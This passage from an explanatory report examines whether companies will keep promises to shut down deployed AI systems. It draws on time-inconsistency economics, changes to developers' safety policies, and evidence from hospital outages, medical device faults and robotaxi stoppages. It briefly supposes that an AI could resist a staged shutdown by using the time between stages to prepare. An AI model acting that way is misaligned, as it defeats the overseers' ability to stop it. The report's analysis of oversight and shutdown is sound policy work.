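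When several companies run parts of the process, stopping it requires all of them to keep their promises. If four companies must act, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four act is 66%. The response to the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, relied on voluntary cooperation between antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers. Perez quotes a participant who recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez wants every company whose help would be needed to stop the system to be bound by an interruption plan before the system goes into use.

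Sienicki and Sienicki add that dependence can weaken control without removing anyone's authority. A company may keep the legal right and physical access to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. The useful test is whether people could take the work back in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki don't think losing that ability is inevitable, and the ENEOS column supports their view, since its operators could still return to conventional control after four years.

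### Why people break promises they meant to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that doesn't want houses built on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But builders know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the better policy, so they build even if the government meant what it said.

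A promise to stop an AI system can fail in the same way. Before *C* rose from 1 to 20, the deployer in the earlier example promised to stop if the risk of a harm of 100 reached 1%. Some years after adoption, the risk reaches 5%.

| | When the deployer promises | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption cost *C* | 1 | 20 |
| Stop threshold *C*/*L* | 1% | 20% |
| Expected harm from continuing at a 5% risk | 5 | 5 |
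| Average result of stopping at a 5% risk | Gain of 4 | Loss of 15 |

Keeping the promise to shut the system down would now cost 20 to avoid an expected harm of 5. A board that kept the system running wouldn't be reckless, and most of its customers would probably be grateful.

Outsiders can foresee all this when the promise is made, so the promise can lose most of its value before anyone tests it. A regulator who expects *C* to reach 20 should read "we will stop at 1%" as "we will stop at 20%", and approve the system only if a risk of up to 20% is acceptable.

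Customers' expectations can make matters worse. For example, a hospital could buy a backup for $200,000. If the developer stopped the model, the hospital would lose $2 million without the backup and $100,000 with it. The hospital thinks there is a 15% chance that the risk will pass the limit at which the developer has promised to stop. If it expects the developer to keep that promise, going without a backup costs $300,000 on average and buying one costs $215,000, so it buys. If it expects the developer to keep the model running anyway, the backup would waste $200,000, so it doesn't buy.

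When every hospital reasons this way, either belief can come true. If hospitals trust the promise, they buy backups, which keeps *C* low enough that the developer will stop. If they distrust it, they buy none, *C* rises, and the developer breaks its promise. The unprepared hospitals have the same effect as the houses on the flood plain.

A good reputation gives a deployer some reason to keep a promise at a loss. In the example, the reputation would have to be worth at least 15 to make up the difference. It may not be worth that much, because few people would think worse of a company for refusing to cut off hospitals.

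So far the deployer has counted everyone's losses equally. A company that bore the full cost of stopping (20, through lost revenue and angry customers) but only a quarter of the harm from a disaster (25 out of 100) would stop only if the risk exceeded 80%. At a 50% risk it would carry on, even though stopping would cost 20 and avoid an expected harm of 50. That decision is bad for everyone else, and time inconsistency doesn't justify it.

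The company may be able to avoid stopping without openly breaking its promise. Perez observes that rules about stopping often leave the regulated company to judge whether the risk has passed the limit. Small risks are hard to estimate, and people with strong reasons not to stop can sincerely arrive at a figure just under the limit, such as 0.9% when the limit is 1%.

### What developers have promised

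Perez compared leading developers' safety frameworks and found that they provide for delaying a model's development or release, but not for halting a model already running. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. Google DeepMind commits to withholding a model if it decides before release that the remaining risk is unacceptable. Microsoft's 2022 standard comes closer, because it lets the developer discontinue a system if evidence shows that it is unfit for a purpose, but the developer may instead fix the problem or stop promoting that use.

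Anthropic used to promise more. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 set out what the company would do if a model needed stronger safeguards than it could supply immediately. Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some responses or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. If several were safe enough, it would choose whichever changed least for customers. If interim measures didn't reduce the risk enough, it would "de-deploy the model and replace it" with a less capable one. It expected to do this rarely.

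Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, the company will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in certain situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors, but that promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes the lead is significant. In situations the policy doesn't cover, the company would "strongly consider" a pause. Perez found nothing in this version about a model already running.

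Anthropic says it adopted the new approach because of competition. It argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, though it says this hasn't happened yet. The change shows that a developer can drop a promise before having to act on it, but it isn't evidence that dependent customers were the cause.

In Kydland and Prescott's terms, the company has replaced a rule with discretion. It now publishes a risk report on its public models every three to six months, explaining whether their benefits justify their risks. This is a sensible question, but each hospital that comes to rely on a model adds to the benefit of keeping it running, so the level of risk that counts as justified will rise with *C*.

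Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also made promises outside their own frameworks by signing the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its systemic risks aren't acceptable. This covers models already in use, so their promises as a whole are a little stronger than those in the frameworks alone. But as Perez notes, each signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

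A promise to pause the training of a new model is much easier to keep. The developer loses time, has expensive computers standing idle and may fall behind a competitor, but no ward or control room loses a service it was using. The developer's losses also don't grow with the number of customers. In August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk, it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls, but development continued. Anthropic disclosed the same month that it had undone some training in February and frozen part of its training in April. These cases show that developers will accept some delay for safety, but they are weak evidence about what the same companies would do with a model that hospitals were using.

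The contrast is less sharp when a developer uses a model in its own research, because the developer is then one of the dependent customers. Pausing the model slows the developer's own staff, including those who would have to investigate the problem.

### Taking the decision out of their hands

A company that doubts its future resolve to shut a system down could install an automatic trigger that stops the system when some measurement passes a limit. Chips that need regular permission to keep running would be a stronger safeguard, but Perez points out that they still depend on who renews the permission and on what evidence. A trigger also responds only to dangers that someone knew how to measure, and it can stop the system without cause. A company that controls the limit can also raise it shortly before the system reaches it.

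Another option is to give the decision to someone who doesn't bear the loss. The European Commission, for example, can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. This would help when a company ignores most of the harm it might do to others. But officials could be too quick to order a stop, since they may be blamed for a disaster but not for an outage. A regulator that counted only a quarter of *C* would have a threshold of 5%. At a 10% risk, it would order a stop that cost 20 to avoid an expected harm of 10.

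The regulator would also need to know enough about a model to decide whether to stop it. Perez calls it a conundrum that the developer, which knows most about a model, also has the most to lose from stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to do this, but only voluntarily. Perez's proposal for emergency orders is meant to limit mistakes in both directions. Each order would state its reasons, set out the conditions for restarting, and expire after a short time unless the authority showed it was still necessary.

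An outside authority can also change what customers expect. A hospital that thinks its supplier would never stop the model may still buy a backup if the government could order a shutdown. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown and describes two more American bills on controlling AI systems that followed the AI Kill Switch Act in September 2026.

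### Why binding the decider isn't enough

All these arrangements make a stop more likely without making it less harmful. When *C* is 20, a fine would have to be at least 19 for the deployer to lose less by stopping at a 1% risk. The deployer would then lose 20 to avoid an expected harm of 1. If stopping meant turning off a hospital's only means of checking drug doses, a manager would be right to refuse.

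A binding rule that nobody would enforce in a real emergency is no more credible than the promise it replaced. A supporter of strict rules could reply that an occasional harmful stop is worth accepting if it makes people believe the promise. Parents and judges sometimes carry out threats for that reason. But outsiders can foresee the harm here too, and they will expect a government to suspend the fine, or a court to delay the order, as soon as patients are in danger.

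To make a shutdown commitment credible, the deployer therefore has to lower *C*. If it can keep *C* at 1, the promise to stop at a 1% risk needs no enforcement, because stopping at 5% leaves everyone better off by 4. A lower *C* also improves a selfish company's decisions. For the deployer that bore only a quarter of the harm, reducing *C* from 20 to 1 lowers the threshold from 80% to 4%, which is still too high but far less dangerous. Fines and outside authorities can then deal with the smaller gap.

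### What it costs to make stopping cheaper

Rehearsal is probably the least disruptive place to start. The developer warns its customers, switches them to their backups for an hour and records what breaks. Suppose a yearly rehearsal at a quiet time causes a loss of 0.1 and reduces the loss from a real stop from 20 to 1. The rehearsal is then worthwhile if the chance of a real stop during the year is above about 0.5%. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to running exercises for incidents, including restricting access to a deployed model in an emergency. The list of governance commitments in the 2026 version doesn't include this. In any case, an exercise inside the developer's offices would show only whether its staff could restrict the model, not whether customers could cope.

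Regulators or owners can also limit how far anyone comes to depend on the AI. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose "bounded autonomy" for AI that acts on critical infrastructure, with four modes of oversight matched to sectors by task complexity, risk level and severity of consequences. They propose it because AI designed for uncertainty that statistics can describe may struggle with a crisis that spreads from one system to the next. People are then most likely to need their own skills when the AI is least reliable. A simple limit might let an AI control only as much of a grid as the operators could take back within ten minutes. This is the most dependable remedy on the list, but owners pay for it every day. A plant that used AI on only half of its columns might give up half the saving, while a competitor with no such limit kept all of it.

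A second supplier lets customers switch when the first one stops, but they have to pay for two contracts and keep their software working with both. The larger problem is capacity, because all of the first supplier's customers would switch at once. If three equal suppliers each use 80% of their capacity and one of them stops, the other two can serve only five-sixths of the total demand. To cover all of it, each would need 20% more capacity, most of which would stand idle in a normal year. Pendleton and colleagues note that investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, so there may not be many suppliers to choose from.

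Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a defined minimum of essential services going during an interruption to AI. That minimum might include triaging patients, authorising payments or maintaining the water supply. Each sector would have its own rules, because the effects of an interruption differ so much between them. American hospitals, grid companies and banks already have to plan for emergencies, much as large banks plan for their own failure, but Perez finds no requirement that they be able to deliver their services without AI. The supervising authority would also need a plan, so that it didn't depend on the system it was ordering someone to stop.

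A continuity duty would require the hospital to prepare backups whether or not it believed the developer's promise. However, customers would bear the expense while the developer collects the revenue, and the burden would be heaviest for small hospitals. A levy on developers could spread the cost, though it would also make AI more expensive for customers who could easily stop using it.

Developers can also stop a system in stages, starting with the least disruptive. In this example, a full stop still causes a loss of 20 and prevents a harm of 100, but most of the danger comes from a few functions.

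| Stage | Cost of this stage | Harm it prevents | Threshold for this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the riskiest functions and refuse new tasks | 2 | 60 | 3.3% |
| Stop everything else | 18 | 40 | 45% |

At a 5% risk, a full stop would cost 20 to avoid an expected harm of 5, so a promise to make one would be hard to believe. The first stage alone would cost 2 and avoid an expected harm of 3, so a deployer could credibly promise it. The interim measures in Anthropic's 2025 policy worked roughly like this.

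Staging is less suitable when nobody knows which functions are dangerous, or when an AI that resists could use the time between stages to prepare. It also gives a reluctant company an excuse to delay the second stage. At a 50% risk both stages are worth carrying out, but a company that has blocked a few functions can point to them as evidence that it has acted.

These measures need upkeep, so the problem of broken promises remains. A hospital short of money will be tempted to skip a rehearsal or let the second contract lapse, and nothing will go wrong that year if it does. But each promise is small, and an inspector can check whether the hospital has kept it, whereas no one can check now whether a board will be willing to switch off the hospital's AI in five years.

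## How much harm interruptions have done

Whether rehearsals, backups and second suppliers are worth paying for depends on how much harm an interruption does without them. This is the first point on which the four views disagree. People who want a stop control that always works tend to think an interruption usually does little harm compared with what it prevents. People who favour a fallback think an unprepared stop can be very harmful, but that preparation removes most of the harm. People who expect shutdown promises to fail think *C* will be large in practice, because few deployers will prepare.

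Few people have measured what happens when an AI system stops in the middle of its work. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals that lost their computers, medical devices that shut down and driverless cars that stopped in the street.

### Hospitals during the CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 crashed the computers that installed it, and staff had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet-facing systems every few hours to detect ransomware, so they could measure the update's effect on the hospitals (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025).

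Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a disruption just after the update. The researchers tried to work out what 1,098 of the affected services did. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including imaging systems, fetal monitors and the portals where staff read patients' records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas. More than half were irrelevant to patients' care or impossible to identify.

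About 58% of the outages detected by scans of hospitals' network addresses ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

This is good evidence of how far one faulty update can reach, but it doesn't show how much harm the update did. Tully and colleagues had no data on patients' outcomes, and they couldn't tell whether a hospital could keep working while its systems were unreachable from outside. They also counted a hospital as disrupted when its number of responding addresses moved unusually far from normal, which sometimes happens by chance, so a few of the 759 may have had no real outage. All the hospitals used record software from one company, Epic.

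### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware locks an organisation's computers until it pays the attackers. A hospital hit by it can lose access to its records, scans and laboratory results for much longer than most hospitals did in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on that outage, reports that when a cyberattack forces a hospital onto its procedures for working without computers, it stays on them for an average of more than 24 days.

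The best study of deaths in these attacks is *Hacked to Pieces?*, a University of Minnesota working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. They identified 74 attacks affecting 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

The researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital on the day staff discovered the attack, since neither the patients nor the hospital could have chosen the timing. They compared these patients with those who had gone home in the previous five weeks. People with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day, and they are sicker on average, so the two groups would have differed even without an attack. To correct for this, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that weren't under attack and subtracted the difference they found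 there.

| Patients | Comparison hospitals | Rise in deaths in hospital | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already admitted, all attacks | Others in the same state | 0.77 percentage points | 21% |
| Already admitted, all attacks | Hospitals attacked later | 1.2 points | 36% |
| Already admitted, 31 most severe attacks | Either group | 1.28 to 1.87 points | 36–55% |
| Admitted in the first week of an attack | Either group | 0.43 to 0.54 points | 13–15% |

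The first estimate is only marginally significant, because a result at least as large would have a 7% probability even if the attacks had no effect. The last is harder to interpret, because a hospital under attack sends some ambulances elsewhere, which changes the mix of patients it treats. The published version, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), reports a 34–38% rise in mortality among patients already admitted, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). If about 35 in every 1,000 such patients would normally die in hospital, that is roughly 12 or 13 more deaths per 1,000.

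In the working paper, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Their definition leaves it unclear whether this count includes deaths in hospital. If it does, many of the additional patients who died may have had only weeks to live. If it doesn't, the result shows only that the survivors did no worse after leaving hospital.

The national total was small. The published study estimated that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, according to a review by Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. That is less than one death for every two hospitals attacked, but the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance.

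The total may be lower partly because patients could go elsewhere. The number of patients at attacked hospitals fell by 17–25% in the first week, but it hardly changed across the surrounding area, so nearby hospitals must have treated most of the others. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at those nearby hospitals. A small study cited by Straw and colleagues had a more worrying result. At hospitals near one attack, the share of patients with cardiac arrests outside hospital who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. But 4.5% could be just one patient in 22, so a few different outcomes would change the result considerably.

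A neighbouring hospital is a much weaker fallback in the countryside. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times further away for rural hospitals than for urban ones.

Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of cyberattacks in 13 countries and also searched Reddit for posts by patients and clinicians, which are unverified. They couldn't calculate an overall death rate because the studies measured different things, and 40 of the 59 were qualitative. The review still helps explain how the harm happens. Some patients, such as those having a stroke, can't wait for a slower process. Others depend on a digital system and can deteriorate quickly without it. Oncologists who had lost their chemotherapy software reconstructed doses from memory, and nurses whose call alarms had failed gave patients bells and whistles to use instead.

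### Shorter failures of record systems

Hospitals' record systems also go down without an attack, usually for much less time. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a comparison in which surgical patients exposed to such an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards. A two-hour operation would have taken about 12 minutes longer. Such delays matter in a busy hospital, but a severe ransomware attack has a far larger effect.

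Physicians at Norwegian hospitals reported even less harm in *No paper, but the same routines*, an interview study from 2008. Most of their outages were planned, so departments could prepare, and the sudden ones lasted up to an hour. The physicians found sudden outages hectic, but none knew of a patient who had been harmed. Planning was only part of the reason, since an hour without records is also much easier to manage than three weeks. The hospitals had also only recently stopped using paper records, so most of the staff would have remembered how to work with them.

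Hospital-wide mortality statistics are a poor way to detect harm from brief disruptions. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospitals, found that those hit by the WannaCry ransomware in May 2017 had a higher mortality index that year. But the index covered the whole year, and hospitals with neglected computers may also have had other problems. An earlier analysis of the attack period, by Ghafur and colleagues (2019), found no increase in deaths.

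### What computer outages can show about AI

All of these hospitals lost general computing, often including records, scans and telephones at the same time, and they could not choose when. An administrator who switches off a model that checks drug orders would normally leave the records and telephones working. The ransomware results are therefore probably too high as an estimate of the harm from removing one AI system from a hospital today.

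These estimates of harm could be too low for a hospital that depends more heavily on AI. The computers in these studies mostly stored and delivered information, and the doctors and nurses still knew how to make the decisions. If AI made many of those decisions and the staff had lost the skill, paper forms would help much less.

The results do show that *C* can be large enough to matter. Suppose switching off a hospital's AI were as disruptive as a ransomware attack and caused 12 more deaths among 1,000 patients, while leaving a faulty AI running might cause 60. The stop threshold would then be 20%. If a good fallback prevented 11 of the 12 deaths, the threshold would fall to under 2%. No study of hospitals has yet measured how many such deaths a fallback would prevent.

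### Medical devices that stop

Automated insulin delivery is closer to the cases this debate is about, because the software decides on a treatment and carries it out. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of an iPhone app used with a Tandem insulin pump. A software error made the app crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery through its wireless connection until the pump shut down and stopped giving insulin. By mid-April that year, Tandem had received 224 reports of injury and none of death. The fault was in the app rather than the dosing algorithm, but without power the pump could run neither the algorithm nor its preset fallback rate.

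In 2025 Tandem warned customers about a speaker fault in some of its insulin pumps. When a pump detected the fault, it stopped delivering insulin and lost its connection to the glucose sensor. The company knew of 59 injuries. It is reasonable to treat the fault as serious, since the pump can't sound an alarm, but stopping insulin is a poor response, especially if the patient is asleep.

Failures that don't interrupt anything can also do a lot of harm. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors could read too low for long periods. A patient or an algorithm that acted on such a reading would give too little insulin. Abbott reported 736 serious adverse events worldwide and seven deaths that may have been linked to the fault. If a faulty sensor had switched off instead, an insulin pump relying on it could at least have returned to its preset rate.

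These totals can't show whether stopping is safer than continuing. Abbott sells far more sensors than Tandem sells pumps, many people don't report injuries, and a report doesn't prove that the device caused the injury. The totals also don't separate patients who had spare insulin and a syringe nearby from those who didn't, so they can't show how much a manual fallback helps.

The removal of NeuroVista's brain implants shows a kind of harm that injury reports would miss. In a trial in Melbourne that began in 2010, surgeons placed electrodes on the brains of 15 people with epilepsy that drugs couldn't control. Software estimated the chance of a seizure, and a handheld device warned the patient with coloured lights. The company later ran out of money, and the participants had their implants removed.

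Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of the participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019). Some had gained confidence and a sense of control from the implant, but its warnings made another feel depressed and less in control of her life. One woman, Rita Leggett, came to see the device as part of herself. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to keep it, and she described losing it as a lasting grief.

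Six interviews are too few to show how common this was, and they didn't measure whether seizures caused more injuries after the removals. Surgeons removed the implants at a planned time, under medical supervision, but this didn't prevent Leggett's loss. Planning can make a transition safe without replacing the function someone loses. NeuroVista had no weaker device to offer her, so her fallback was to live without warnings again.

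### Robotaxis that stopped in the street

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car that is unsure may ask a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed and then waits for the answer, which is a sensible precaution on an ordinary day.

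According to Waymo (2026), a required response to questions from California's utilities commission, the cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to rise far above normal. Remote workers took longer to reply, and some cars sat at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, about 60, someone retrieved the car. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and that some of the cars it retrieved had parked out of the way.

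The remote workers were the cars' fallback, and the power cut made many cars need them at once. Suppose 800 cars each need help once an hour and each request takes a minute. About 13 workers could keep up if the requests were evenly spaced. If each car needs help every five minutes, the company needs 160 workers. A fallback that works well every day for a year may therefore still be too small for an emergency like the power cut.

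The city's evidence is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Firefighters at the substation had to take time to move a third Waymo. A public transport vehicle waited 41 minutes behind a stopped car.

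Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. They had about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that staff were too busy to record everything and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It does not say what happened to the patient in the ambulance. The harm to traffic and emergency services is clear, but nobody has shown that the stopped cars caused a death.

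Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new trips but not the whole process, because cars already on the road still had to reach a depot or somewhere to park.

At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transport authority (SFCTA). Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how much harm the stoppage did or judge how much of it extra staff would have prevented.

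### When leaving the road does the harm

Designers often have a driverless car pull over after a problem, because standing still can be dangerous. On 2 October 2023, pulling over made a collision in San Francisco much worse. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

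Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car tried to move out of traffic because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Moving would have been reasonable after a side impact.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, concluding that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented their safety. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. That was the right change for a car with a person underneath it, but a rule that cars should always stay still would further delay an ambulance stuck behind one.

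A car's safe state therefore changes with who is near it and who needs to get past, much as a reactor's changes during a batch. The software's estimates of both may be uncertain.

### What regulators have changed

California adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Local officials can declare an area off limits in an emergency, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. Companies must also report when their cars become immobilised.

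These rules are useful, and the first would have saved dispatchers hours on 20 December. The two-minute rule would have helped the fire crew less. The city had already sent two messages asking companies to avoid the area around the burning building, and a Waymo still blocked the street eight minutes after the second. A car that is waiting for an overloaded remote worker may not be able to obey an order to leave.

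The emergency rules took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*. Three days later, stalled Waymos contributed to gridlock in San Francisco during the Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). By the end of July, there was also a federal proposal to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

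Regulators can also stop part of a service. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other cities too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars could still use ordinary streets, so passengers lost speed and convenience but could usually still travel. Such a ban does much less harm than an order that halts every car wherever it is.

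### How much preparation removes

The best way to measure how much preparation helps would be to compare places that had rehearsed a fallback with similar places that hadn't. Neither the CrowdStrike study nor the main ransomware study does this. McGlave and colleagues found more deaths in the most severe attacks, but an attack may be severe because the hospital was unprepared or because the attackers did more damage.

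Around 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It agreed to pause again before heavy rain on 23 November, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). A car already in its depot can't block a flooded street, so the second pause avoided most of the harm that came with the first. People still lost the service, but they could plan another way to travel.

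That comparison involves one company and two storms, with no published measure of the harm in either case. It is also a favourable case for planning, because a city has buses and human drivers as alternatives, and forecasts give a day's warning of a storm, while an AI may start to misbehave without warning.

After the power cut, Waymo added an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. Both changes address the cause Waymo identified, but they may not be enough, because the next emergency could overload the remote workers for a different reason or cut off the cars' contact with them.

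On this evidence, an interruption that nobody has prepared for can clearly do serious harm. Most of the harm comes when the outage is long, affects many systems at once or leaves people without an alternative. Preparation could plausibly prevent most of it, particularly the harm from the transition, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Measuring a planned removal

Deployers could largely settle how much harm interruptions do by taking AI systems offline on purpose and measuring the effects. A trial could begin in hospitals, which already schedule some computer downtime as a drill, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*.

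A hospital that uses AI to check drug orders could hide the AI's advice from staff during 20 four-hour periods, chosen at random over a year. Half of the wards, also chosen at random, would rehearse the manual procedure beforehand. The AI would keep checking orders during these periods, and a pharmacist outside the trial would see its warnings and step in if staff missed a dangerous error. The hospital could then compare how many errors staff missed and how long patients waited for their drugs.

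A trial like this should count missed errors rather than deaths. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 3.5% to 4.7%, researchers would need about 4,300 patients in each group, and they would be allowing some of those patients to die. Detecting a rise in missed errors from 5% to 8% would take only about 1,100 drug orders in each group, and the pharmacist could correct most of the errors before they reached anyone.

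A chemical plant can first test interruptions in a simulator. Engineers could cut off the AI at random moments, including during a disturbance, and record how often the temperature passed its limit with operators who had practised and those who hadn't. They would then need to repeat some of these tests in the real plant at low-risk times, because the simulator might not include faults such as a sticking valve.

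SFMTA has asked regulators to make robotaxi companies test their emergency plans with public agencies, including on the road. A city could ask a company, without warning, to clear one district on a busy evening, and time how long the last car takes to leave the traffic lanes. Repeating the exercise with twice as many cars would show whether the company's remote workers could keep up as its fleet grew.

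The results could change minds on every side. If unrehearsed removals turned out to do little harm, deployers could use a stop control freely, and much of the worry about broken promises would go away. If rehearsal reduced the harm from 20 to 1, that would be a strong reason to require it. If the harm stayed near 20 however often people practised, the deployer would learn that its fallback doesn't work while it could still choose to rely on the AI less.

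## Whether people can take over from the AI

Many plans for removing an AI rely on people to take over its work. A plant reverts to manual operation, a hospital brings in extra pharmacists, or a patient whose insulin pump has failed uses a syringe. These plans depend on whether those people can do the work, which is the second point on which the four views differ. People who favour a fallback often count on operators to run the process, or to step in if a simpler controller can't cope. People who expect shutdown promises to fail think the operators will be out of practice or gone by the time they are needed.

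### The hardest moments with the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, points out that designers often automate a process plant because they consider its operators unreliable, and then leave the operators whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. One of these is taking over when the automation fails. Something is usually wrong with the process then, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload. But the operator has had little practice, because the automation does the routine work that people learn from.

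The operator's other task is to watch the automation, which people do badly. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.

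Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe slowly clogs. The AI opens the coolant valve a little further each hour, and the temperature stays at 140°C until the valve is fully open. The operator then takes over a process that looked normal a few minutes earlier and has no spare cooling left.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper argues from earlier studies and doesn't measure how much skill people lose or how quickly. Her reasoning seems to apply at least as well to an AI controller that runs for years without trouble.

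Operators can fail to take over from the AI because they don't know what the process is doing, no longer know how to control it, or are too few. These problems need different remedies. For example, an expert called in from home may know how to control the process but not what it has been doing.

### Losing track of the process

According to Bainbridge, operators who control a plant by hand keep predictions and decisions in their heads as well as the latest readings, for example that this batch is running hot and will need more cooling in ten minutes. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching an AI may have no such picture, and has to act on very little information if the takeover is urgent.

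Experiments on automated driving have timed how long people take to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Driving well again can take longer. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), another simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. Most drivers have years of practice and can see the road, but a plant operator has to work out the state of the process from instruments, which probably takes longer.

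People can take over from the AI only if the process gives the operator enough time. Suppose the reactor's operator needs 15 minutes to understand what is happening, and it takes 1 more minute to adjust the cooling and for the change to take effect. The reactor becomes dangerous at 180°C and heats at a steady rate once the AI stops.

| Situation | Time the process allows | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 140°C, heats by 2°C a minute | 20 minutes | 4 minutes to spare |
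| Starts at 155°C, heats by 2°C a minute | 12.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes short |
| Starts at 140°C, heats by 5°C a minute | 8 minutes | 8 minutes short |
| Same as above, but the operator gets 10 minutes' warning while the AI still holds the temperature | 18 minutes | 2 minutes to spare |

In the second row, managers have raised the temperature to increase output, and people can no longer take over from the AI. The last row shows the value of an early warning. In the third row, a warning would have to come at least 8 minutes ahead. Honeywell's platform gives an average of 5 to 10 minutes' warning, which might or might not be enough.

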